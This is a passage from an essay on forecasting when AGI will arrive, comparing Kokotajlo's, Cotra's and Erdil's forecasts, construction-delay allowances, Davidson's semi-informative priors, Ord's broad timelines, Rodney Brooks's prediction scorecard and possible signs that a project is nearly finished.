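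Erdil's forecast had a late median and a very wide spread. A lognormal forecast with a median of 40 years and s = 1.5 gives a 6% chance that AGI arrives within four years, a 34% chance that it takes more than 75 years and a 16% chance that it takes more than 175. These are close to the odds he gave, which included a 6% chance of AGI by 2027. If he had been confident in his median and used s = 0.5, the chance of AGI within four years would have been about 1 in 500,000.

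A smooth curve is still only an approximation. Kokotajlo and Cotra both thought that AI companies could scale up quickly for a few years just by spending more on existing chips. After that, the chip industry would have to grow, which takes longer. Someone who believes this should expect AGI either fairly soon or much later, with a lower probability in between than a lognormal forecast gives.

The three of them also estimated how their odds of AGI by 2027 would change if Kokotajlo's fast scenario began to come true.

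| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Millions of people treat agents as coworkers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's doubts shrink a little at each stage, because she thought each stage might need bigger models or more work than Kokotajlo assumed. Most of Erdil's disappear in the last row, where his odds rise by a factor of more than 40 and Kokotajlo's only about double. Erdil was allowing for an obstacle he couldn't name, so he would remain doubtful until AI was doing the whole job. He added that his final figure would be much lower if AI could do the research but not the other work of running the company.

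### Allowances for construction projects

Governments have used standard allowances for years. In 2003 the UK Treasury published ranges of percentages for planners to add to their estimates to correct for optimism, based on a study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald of 50 large public projects. Planners start at the top of each range and move down as they show that they have dealt with the main risks.

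| Type of project | Added to construction time | Added to construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development | 10–54% | 10–200% |

The largest time allowance is 54%, a delay ratio of about 1.5. The cost allowances are much bigger, so a skeptic who cites famous cost overruns as evidence about dates will overestimate the likely delay.

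Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on large projects, has collected far more data. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects, of which only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time. The next table gives his average cost overruns for six types of project, adjusted for inflation, and separates out the projects that went at least 50% over budget.

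| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share at least 50% over budget | Average overrun of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

The average overrun is a poor guide in information technology, where most projects finish fairly close to budget but about one in six costs several times what its planners expected. Solar farms do best, partly because builders install the same panel thousands of times. Flyvbjerg's data show smaller overruns in schedule than in cost, as do the Treasury's. In a 2014 study of 245 large dams, he and his colleagues found that costs ran 96% over budget on average, while construction took 44% longer than planned.

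Flyvbjerg recommends that planners find a reference class, look up the whole range of its overruns, and choose an allowance according to how much risk they can accept. He helped Britain's transport department do this in 2004. For a railway, the department added 40% to the budget for an even chance of staying within it, or 57% for an 80% chance. The method therefore raises the central estimate and also allows for the range of outcomes around it.

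These percentages don't transfer to AGI, which has no agreed design and no official estimate of the kind they were meant to correct. Adding 54% to all three medians from 2023 would turn 4, 13 and 40 years into about 6, 20 and 62. Kokotajlo's forecast may need a correction like that, but Erdil's already includes a huge allowance for surprises, so adding another would count the same doubt twice.

Flyvbjerg can show how late dams usually are only because people have completed hundreds of them. Nobody has built an AGI, and other projects that nobody has completed, such as the X-33 or an HIV vaccine, have no final delay to put in a database. Forecasters who add a percentage to the schedule are assuming that the project will eventually succeed.

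### Forecasting an invention nobody has made

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed a method for this situation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asked what someone should expect if they knew only roughly what kind of invention AGI is, how long people had been trying to build it, and that they hadn't succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted the years of trying from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field.

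The method treats each year as a trial that can succeed or fail. A forecaster first chooses p, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate after every failure. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/p)

and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + 1/p + m − 1)

If p is 1/300 and the field has failed for 70 years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. The chance within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

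The result depends heavily on p. The simplest choice is Laplace's rule, an 18th-century formula that in effect sets p at 1/2. That would give AGI a 12% chance over the next ten years, but it also implies that the founders of the field had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson rejected it for this reason, among others, and looked for more sensible values in several reference classes, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. Half of these conjectures took longer than about 117 years to resolve, which implies roughly a 1-in-170 chance each year. Davidson settled on values of p between about 1/1,000 and 1/100, which give AGI a chance of between 0.9% and 5.6% over the next ten years.

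Past failure is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible unless someone expected early success. Suppose two people in 1956 each thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. After 70 years without AGI, that estimate would rise to 95% for someone who otherwise followed Laplace's rule, but only to 24% for someone who gave AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year, assuming it was possible.

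Counting years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2025. Davidson therefore also counted growth in research effort and computing power. In a simplified version of his calculation, one trial is the average growth of a past year, and p is still 1/300. If the total amount of AI research grew by 10% a year in the past and now grows by 20%, the next ten years count as about 19 trials, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 4.9% rather than 2.6%.

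The computing power used to train the largest AI systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months after that, for a total of about 64 doublings in 70 years. Another ten years at the faster pace would add 20 doublings, equal to about 22 years of growth at the 70-year average, so the chance of AGI in that decade would be 5.6%. If money ran short and the pace fell back to a doubling every 20 months, the chance would be 1.7%. The forecast therefore depends partly on continued funding, as it does for fusion.

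In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable assumptions gave 1% to 18%. Counting only years, with p = 1/300, would have given about 4%.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, called the method useless. The reader argued that nobody can say what the first trial was, let alone give it a sensible probability or use it to predict later trials. The objection is strong if the method is meant to predict a date by itself. With a p of 1/300, the chance doesn't reach 50% for another 369 years, which almost nobody in the field would accept. The method also counts the year in which AI won Olympiad gold as another failed trial.

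It works better as a starting point. To move from 2.6% for the next ten years to 50%, someone needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming within the decade as if it isn't. Rapid progress on mathematics and coding, fast-growing revenue and AI that helps with AI research might together be that strong. A skeptic can then point to the evidence that seems overrated, which is easier to argue about than unknown unknowns in general.

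### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues for a wide spread of possible dates in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. He forecasts when AI will be transformative, meaning that it could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his forecast, runs from 3 to 100 years.

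Part of Ord's case is that well-informed people still disagree by decades. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach. Averaging their 2023 odds of AGI by 2027 gives about 25%. Someone who trusted Kokotajlo's record more and gave him half the weight would get 32%, so the exact weights matter less than including all three.

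Ord also points out that many of these forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then.

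Both forecasts are skewed towards later dates, even when measured by ratios. Kokotajlo's early limit is a quarter of his median wait, so a balanced spread would put his late limit at four times the median, or 16 years, but it is more than 25. A balanced spread would put Ord's late limit at 48 years, but it is 100. Kokotajlo told Conrad that unknown unknowns should push in both directions, but his own forecast leaves more room for delay than for faster progress.

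Ord warns that wide uncertainty doesn't justify picking any date you like. A government told that transformative AI is "somewhere between 3 and 100 years" away can't plan only for the 2060s. But a project that takes five years to produce results is still worth considering, because Ord sees only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive first.

One reader of *Broad Timelines* objected that Ord had combined events that might happen years apart, and wanted a separate forecast for each. In one passage, Ord describes the threshold he is forecasting as the point when AI could take over, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. Suppose AI doubled that pace in 2030, made half of all people unemployable in 2036 and could take over in 2042. Someone who knew all three dates exactly would still have to give Ord a 12-year range.

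Another reader doubted that the gaps would be so long, because AI that had replaced half of all workers would probably also be speeding up AI research enormously. Ord accepts that his threshold is vague but thinks a precise one can be less useful. For example, a forecast for 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people. Separate forecasts would probably narrow Ord's range somewhat, but not by most of a century. Kokotajlo forecast a single event, and his range still ran from one year to more than 25 years.

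## Whether AGI is held to a different standard

Enthusiasts and skeptics about AGI accuse each other of inconsistency. Enthusiasts say that skeptics add years to AGI forecasts that they never added to forecasts for rockets or vaccines. Skeptics say that enthusiasts dismiss Elon Musk's dates for driverless cars but believe similar dates for AGI from the heads of AI companies. Each accusation could be true of some people. It might also be reasonable to allow a different amount of time for delays with AGI, since it differs from other projects in ways that affect how long it will take.

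The accusations are easiest to check against people who made dated forecasts in several fields, because anyone can compare the allowances they made in each field. Few people have made such forecasts and then tracked how accurate they were.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to grade them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. Most take the form "no earlier than 2028" or "by 2028", and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In his mid-2026 summary, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts 19 dates as still open and the other 34 as settled, although he graded seven of the 34 before they fell due.

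The table below follows the literal wording of those 34, though Brooks doesn't always grade them that way. It counts "not in my lifetime" as a "no earlier than" date.

| Field | "No earlier than" dates | Happened too soon | "By" dates | Happened too late or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10 | 2 | 0 | |
| Robotics and AI | 8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

By this count Brooks was right about 29 of the 34. He was too optimistic in predicting a talking AI system with a long-term memory by 2025, weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and a second American company launching people into orbit by 2022. Boeing became that second company in 2024. He accepts all three as misses, although people who use today's chatbots might disagree about the first.

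He was twice too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that none would take people wherever they liked within part of a major city before 2032, but Waymo has done that in San Francisco since 2024. He also expected no driverless taxi service before 2021, but Waymo opened one in the Phoenix area in October 2020.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) doesn't count these predictions as misses, because people help the cars remotely. He repeated a common belief that the cars get this help every few miles, but in California they get it about once every 200 miles. His 2019 conditions for a true robotaxi also didn't mention remote help. He has a point that remote helpers cost money and that executives in 2017 were promising cars that needed no human help, but it seems fairer to count both predictions as wrong.

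Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News had already argued about this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion of Brooks's previous grades. One suspected that he would still deny that Waymos drive themselves even if they needed help only once every 1,000 miles. Another replied that a car people operate isn't self-driving by any sensible definition.

They also disputed his prediction that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks says that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, were that thing. But language models are deep learning on a larger scale, so it's hard to see how they could be its successor. On a strict reading, the prediction is still open, since its window runs to 2027.

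Some readers thought "no earlier than" predictions were too easy. A prediction that flying cars won't be common before 2025 is correct even if they never become common. A defender answered that the predictions were bold in 2018, when executives were promising many of these things within a few years. Brooks keeps a list of 20 such promises about driverless cars. By his count, 18 were due by the end of 2025 and none came true.

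The form of the predictions is a bigger problem for comparing fields. A "no earlier than" date can fail only if the event happens early, and all ten of the settled dates for cars have that form. Brooks therefore couldn't be scored as too optimistic about cars, even though he was. He said electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American sales before 2027, which critics in 2018 thought absurdly pessimistic. The electric share of sales in 2025 was under 8.5%. Brooks partly corrects for this problem by using a separate color for a "no earlier than" date that has long passed without the event.

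Brooks made a similar error about Mars. SpaceX was promising to land cargo there by 2022, and he added four years, doubling the wait. SpaceX has yet to send any. Brooks is a famous skeptic and deliberately allowed for delay, but he was still, in his own words, "a little too optimistic" overall.

Brooks's record in AI doesn't show the same thing about AGI, because his list of AI predictions is mostly about robots and what the press would write. It includes nothing on mathematics, programming or exams, where other forecasters underestimated AI the most. It also has no prediction of how often Falcon 9 would fly, and Brooks says he was greatly surprised that its launches grew 38% a year for eight years.

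Brooks added far more time to enthusiasts' forecasts for AGI than to their forecasts for Mars. In a 2018 book of interviews by Martin Ford, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, or 11 years away. Brooks said 2200, or 182 years away, and has since said he wished he had said 2300. His wait for AGI was about 17 times as long as Kurzweil's, while his wait for cargo on Mars was twice as long as the enthusiasts'. The average answer of the book's 18 forecasters was 2099. Without Brooks, the average was about 2093, or 75 years away, and his wait was more than twice that long.

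### Other people who forecast several fields

A group of forecasters is better evidence than one man. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. The 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers.

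| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance given to what AI achieved on four benchmarks | 9.7% | 24.6% | Happened |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The superforecasters answered questions about both AI and climate, while the experts on each subject were different people. The superforecasters expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology, which supports the enthusiasts' accusation. They also gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. The superforecasters' errors on the benchmarks are a reason to be somewhat suspicious of that 1%.

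But the AI questions were about software, and the climate questions were about plants that companies have to build. Brooks was also too optimistic about spacecraft and robots. Perhaps people overestimate how fast companies can build physical things and underestimate how fast software improves, whether or not the software is AI. Solar panels are an exception, since they are physical and still beat most forecasts, although factories make them by the million.

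Six results are too few to choose between these explanations. None of the settled questions was about driverless cars or rockets, so the tournament can't show how the same people would have judged them. It does give a reason for modesty about expert judgment in general, because individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

Musk has made forecasts about driverless cars, reusable rockets and AGI. In 2022 he said that AGI would probably exist by 2029, and critics in Fortune (2022) reminded readers of the robotaxis he had promised. In May 2024 he moved the date up to "next year". By December 2025 he was saying that it might come in 2026 (Gizmodo, 2025). He seems to leave almost no time for problems in any of the three fields.

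The critics had good reason to ignore Musk's 2029 date for AGI, but his record of predicting driverless cars wasn't evidence that AGI would be late. When a forecaster is unreliable, the sensible response is to check other evidence. Several people with better forecasting records, including Legg and Kokotajlo, now give dates close to his.

### Reasons to allow more time for AGI

AGI has no agreed definition, and some definitions are easier to meet than others. This is mostly a reason to forecast a wider range of dates rather than a later date. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, thought in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI.

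A definition of AGI that gets harder to meet as AI improves does push the date back. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, includes two examples. Narayanan doubts that running a successful company is a fixed ability, since success means beating rivals who can use the same AI. Cotra mentions a proposal to measure what share of the open problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, AI solves. Once AI can fix a certain kind of bug, people will use it for every bug of that kind, leaving open only the problems it can't solve. AI could improve every year and still never reach 100% on this measure. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs on the day of the forecast, as Habryka did by asking about jobs that were fully remote in 2023.

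The lack of an agreed design is a better reason for a larger allowance. In a 2025 survey, about three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. If they are right, AGI needs at least one more invention, and nobody can list the steps to an invention in advance. Some enthusiasts reply that a new approach could take over quickly. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of language models, and seven years later such models were winning Olympiad gold. Researchers now have far more money and computing power to develop the next idea.

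Skeptics can cite the same history. After more than eight years of extraordinary investment, language models still can't do all cognitive work, so a new idea might take a decade even if it progressed as fast. Uncertainty about the design mainly justifies giving substantial probability to late dates, as Erdil did in 2023. It doesn't justify ruling out early dates, because the current approach might be enough.

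AGI would also have extraordinary consequences, so people reasonably want strong evidence before they believe in it. But greater consequences don't make a technology harder to build. Physicists went from discovering nuclear fission to testing an atomic bomb in six and a half years. The importance of AGI affects when it arrives only through how people respond. Investors may spend more because AGI would be valuable, and governments may slow it down because it would be dangerous.

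Skeptics who find the predicted consequences of AGI implausible should doubt those consequences rather than the date of its arrival. Narayanan expects AI to change the economy gradually over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies, because most employers will adopt it slowly. Someone could accept his view and still think that the first AGI will exist by 2030. Cotra similarly says that AI may take a very long time to reach the last job in medicine or law, but that its first dangerous use could come much sooner, because criminals don't wait for regulatory approval.

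The failure of old AI forecasts is now a weak reason to doubt AGI timelines, because most of the recent ones have underestimated the pace of progress. If Simon's forecast is a reason to expect AGI later, the forecasts about the Olympiad are also a reason to expect it somewhat sooner. The main exception is robotics, where Brooks's optimism still looks like a reason for caution.

Narayanan gives the most specific reason to expect delay. He thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. An AI that drives or books travel must learn from failures that occur only with real customers, so its makers have to wait for those failures, and customers are reluctant to be test subjects. Mistakes are also more serious in some tasks than in others. An AI that writes research reports can be useful even if it makes some errors, but one that shops can waste its user's money.

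Cotra replies that practice on some tasks might replace practice on others. Companies can train AI on games, code and simulations, where examples are easy to produce, until it learns new tasks as quickly as people do. She suggests that after 10 million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. If a company could supply 1,000 real examples a day, that would take ten days instead of 27 years.

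She also doubts that AI has to become reliable in steps, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, as driverless cars did. In her view, AI is already superhuman at some tasks but worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and at learning from a few examples. If it caught up in both, it might become reliable at many jobs at once. Narayanan agreed that this was possible but thought slow progress more likely.

He gave specific examples of what would change his mind. One was a company developing a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the lab. Another was an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. As of April 2025, he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents that reliable.

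The evidence since then is mixed. During 2025, AI got much better at mathematics and code but improved less at work that is hard to check, as Narayanan would have expected. Waymo, however, now starts service in new cities much faster than it did at first. Most of what its cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently carried over to San Diego and Tampa. This partly supports Cotra, though the cars learned it on real streets.

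Narayanan's argument justifies a larger allowance for jobs in which mistakes have serious consequences and practice is slow. It applies much less to AI research, because an AI company can give its own systems as much practice as it can afford and check many of the results by computer. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to improve AI and chips, and will apply it to ordinary jobs only after it has become far more capable. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to come from products in use. But he said his views would change substantially if AI companies started letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

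### Whether enthusiasts allow too little

Brooks argues that enthusiasts forget how hard much simpler problems have been. He wrote in 2019 that an AGI ought to be able to drive a car as well as a person, so AGI can't arrive before AI can drive that well. Urmson had just said that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer.

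The logic is sound if AGI has to be able to drive, but the dates don't follow. Urmson was describing how long the cars would take to spread, not when the first ones would work. His estimate also presumably assumed that engineers would keep improving ordinary driving software. If someone built an AGI in 2035 and it could drive, Urmson's forecast would be wrong. Even if AI drivers took until 2049 or 2069, that wouldn't support a date of 2200.

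The argument also depends on the definition of AGI. An AI system that did all the cognitive work people do at desks might still be a poor driver, because driving requires reacting within a fraction of a second to things it has never seen.

Other skeptics make a broader version of the argument. Driving is routine, they say, and most teenagers learn it in a few dozen hours. AI has needed millions of miles of practice and still needs human help, so it must be very far from replacing scientists or managers, who face new situations all the time. Enthusiasts answer that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do, because it can make up for learning slowly by practicing far more than any person could. Waymo's cars learned inefficiently and now crash much less than human drivers. Extra practice works for driving because every trip resembles millions of others, but it would work less well for jobs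 that change from month to month. The skeptics are right to allow more time for those jobs.

The accusation about AI companies is easier to test. The date in a good forecast should hardly move, but someone who always says that AGI is three years away will make the date one year later every year, as Musk nearly did with driverless cars.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Movement |
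|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Driverless Teslas | In 2015: 2017 | In 2019: 2020 | 3 years later in 4 years |
| ITER | First plasma | In 2006: 2016 | In 2016: 2025 | 9 years later in 10 years |
| Elon Musk | AGI | In May 2024: 2025 | In December 2025: 2026 | 1 year later in 1.6 years |
| Dario Amodei | Human-level AI, loosely defined | In August 2023: 2025 or 2026 | In February 2025: 2026 or 2027 | 1 year later in 1.5 years |
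| Demis Hassabis | AGI | In January 2025: 2028 to 2030 | In October 2026: 2028 or 2029 | Almost none |

Skeptics have compared Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Musk because of the two forecasts in the table. Todd replied that the forecasts describe different things. In 2023 Amodei described an AI that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour of conversation. In 2025 he predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which could do original scientific research. Todd also noted that Amodei expressed some uncertainty both times.

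Todd seems to be right about this pair. The first forecast came true roughly on time, and the second isn't due until the end of 2027. But Amodei was too early in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In late 2024 Hassabis said that AGI might be as little as ten years away. He shortened that forecast sharply within months and has kept the new dates nearly unchanged since.

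AI leaders as a group don't have a record like Musk's, although two forecasts from each person can't prove much. Adjusting for the delay ratios Todd found for them would multiply their forecast timelines by between one and three. Multiplying by ten because of Starship would apply Musk's record to other people.

The heads of AI companies have investors to impress, as carmakers did, so their forecasts deserve less trust than those of people with nothing to sell. But AI differs in what the people doing the work believe. Christiano found that engineers in the industry privately thought his odds for driverless cars were much too high. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that AI would transform the world within ten years, and the AI researchers he most respected tended to think that was too low. Those researchers could all be wrong, but unlike the engineers, they weren't privately contradicting their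 bosses.

### What is different about AGI

Companies can test software much faster than they can test rockets, so they find unforeseen problems sooner. Suppose a project has 50 hidden problems, and each appears only after the previous one is fixed. SpaceX has flown Starship about four times a year since 2023, and at one problem per flight it would need more than 12 years to find them all. A software company that ran one full test a day would need less than two months. This justifies adding less time for delays to an AGI forecast than to a rocket forecast, but only for abilities that a quick test can measure. If each test has an AI run a small business for two months, finding all 50 problems would take more than eight years.

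Software is also easy to copy. Waymo had to buy and equip every car in its fleet, whereas an AI company can run another copy of a working system wherever it has spare chips. This shortens the time between the first AGI and its widespread use, although a shortage of computing power might delay the copies. Easy copying doesn't make the first AGI arrive sooner, so it matters only for forecasts of AGI's effects.

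AGI, like the Covid-19 vaccines, has several developers working in parallel, so forecasters can allow less time for accidents, lawsuits and bad management than they would for a project with a single builder, such as ITER. But they should allow just as much time for an obstacle that every company would face.

AGI is unusual because early versions of it, unlike early rockets, can help to build later ones. If AI speeds up research, it shortens both the planned work and many of the unforeseen delays. Suppose that ten years of work remain at today's pace, and that AI doubles the pace after three years. The remaining seven years of work then take three and a half, so the project finishes in six and a half years. If unforeseen problems add another ten years of work, the project takes eleven and a half years, which is a delay of only five years.

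To be consistent, forecasters who expect such a speed-up should therefore add fewer years for surprises than they would for a rocket with as many unknowns. The difference depends on the size of the speed-up and when it starts. Forecasters who extend a recent trend also have to avoid counting AI's help twice, since AI was already contributing to that trend. And AI can't shorten every delay. It might fix a flaw in a training method overnight, but it couldn't do much about a power station two years behind schedule or a law that stopped companies from training larger models.

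## Signs that a project was close to completion

Forecasters who can tell that a project is nearly finished can allow less time for surprises, because fewer remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that forecasters won't be able to tell how close AGI is.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that they can leave without looking silly. He expects no event to do this for AGI, because people will be able to explain away every warning.

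He also claims, more importantly for timelines, that inventions often seem decades away until a few years before they arrive, even to the people who make them. An expert who can't see how to solve a problem feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. The date also depends on what the leading team knows, and almost everyone else knows less.

Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no program would score 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs seem to have first passed 80% in 2019, so that prediction probably held, but narrowly.

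### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

Yudkowsky notes that in 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it two years later. He also notes that in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but Fermi oversaw the first one three years later.

The story about Wilbur Wright's pessimism is true in outline. The brothers' 1901 glider had much less lift than they had calculated, and they went home discouraged. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's later account, in which he predicted that people would fly someday but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. The figure of fifty years comes from a speech Wilbur gave in France in 1908. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission,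 the brothers almost gave up, but an invitation for Wilbur to address a society of engineers kept them going.

Wright's speech, only weeks after the gloomy prediction, sounds much more hopeful. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) divided the difficulties into three kinds: wings, engines, and balancing and steering. He said that engineers had partly solved the first two and that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved the third. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground, but nobody could steer it. The engineer Octave Chanute, who introduced him, said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 to 10 pounds per horsepower in fifteen years.

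The Wrights flew in December 1903. By October 1905 they had a practical airplane that could turn and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. Wilbur's list wasn't quite right, since the brothers still had to work out why their wings produced so little lift, but it was a far better guide to the date than his feeling that flight was a lifetime away.

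Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, describes Fermi's doubt in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. In early 1939, a few weeks after physicists in America learned that uranium atoms can split, Szilard sent Fermi a warning that this might lead to a bomb. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, that splitting uranium released neutrons and could therefore start a chain reaction.

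On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a one-afternoon experiment. By early summer Fermi and Szilard were inclined to think that a mixture of uranium and water would work, until another physicist showed them their mistake. The first chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Fermi had expressed his 90% doubt almost four years before this success, and he changed his mind considerably within months. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he has no citation for it.

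Szilard's own case better supports Yudkowsky's argument. He was the most enthusiastic believer in the chain reaction, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British navy to withdraw his patent on it because he couldn't make it work. He learned about fission in January and asked for the patent back that month. The chain reaction succeeded less than four years after he had given up.

Yudkowsky is right that experts can despair shortly before they succeed, but his examples don't show that useful evidence was missing. Wilbur Wright could say which problem was left, and almost four years before the first nuclear chain reaction, the discovery of fission showed Szilard that one might be possible.

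In a related objection, Katja Grace (2021) doubts that people need a fire alarm, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In her experience, someone mentions a smell, someone else goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as it learns more. She thinks scientists' concern about genetic engineering in the 1970s also grew gradually, from a few people worried about some experiments, without any single event that convinced everyone. She expects evidence about AGI to build up the same way, and recommends choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone has a social reason to dismiss them.

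### Six possible signs

Forecasters could look for at least six signs that a project is nearly finished.

As a project nears completion, its forecast completion date may stop moving back. If a project was ten years away in 2016 and is still ten years away now, its builders have been finding new work as fast as they finished the old. A date that holds for several years suggests that they know what work is left. Research on US defense contracts seemed to support this. In *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), Christensen and Heise divided the budgeted cost of completed work by its actual cost for 155 contracts. The ratio rarely changed by more than 0.1 after a contract was 20% complete. A contractor who had delivered 80 cents' worth of planned work per dollar spent by then would probably finish with a figure between 70 and 90 cents.

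*Does Project Performance Stability Exist?* (Henderson and Zwikael, 2008) challenged the finding. In its sample of construction and technology projects, the ratio often didn't settle until the work was more than 80% complete. Both studies also used projects with a full list of tasks, but nobody can say when AGI is 20% complete. A forecast of a distant date can also stay the same because nothing has tested it yet. For example, American panels in 1990 and 1995 both gave 2025 as the date for a fusion plant.

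Another sign is a full-scale version that works in real conditions, as Waymo's cars did in Phoenix. Such a version has already faced many of the problems that a model or a demonstration avoids. But it may work in only one place or, like the Space Shuttle, cost too much. For some projects the sign also comes too late to be a warning, because the first full-scale version is the goal itself, as it was with the nuclear chain reaction.

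One possible sign is a measured trend approaching a threshold that someone named in advance, which is close to what Grace recommends. Naming the threshold first stops people from picking whichever one the trend is about to cross. Forecasters can still go wrong if the trend stalls, as fusion's triple product did, or if crossing the threshold isn't enough. Moravec's $10 million computer matched his estimate of the brain's speed, but it couldn't think.

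The list of remaining problems may shrink, as Wilbur Wright's did. *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), by the programmer Steve Newman, explains that this can mislead because engineers discover some problems only after solving others. A car that can't stay in its lane never drives far enough to encounter windblown trash, and one that can't handle trash never encounters many fire crews. A growing list can therefore be a sign of progress. By 2023 driverless cars had covered millions of miles, and their makers were still finding new problems, including people who put traffic cones on the hoods to confuse the cars and a Cruise car that drove into wet concrete. Newman thought AGI was a similar problem, with a finish line that moves away almost as fast as researchers approach it.

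Insiders may be more optimistic than outsiders because they know about unpublished results and about problems they have quietly solved. But people who expect a technology to succeed are also more likely to work on it, and many of them own shares. Their private statements are better evidence than their bosses' announcements.

Christiano found that engineers who worked on driverless cars were privately doubtful, while the AGI researchers he most respected were privately optimistic. Other people, including investors, public intellectuals and most machine-learning researchers, seemed to view the two technologies similarly. That makes the difference between the insiders more striking, but he had asked only three engineers. He also chose the AI researchers because he respected them, and people tend to respect those who agree with them.

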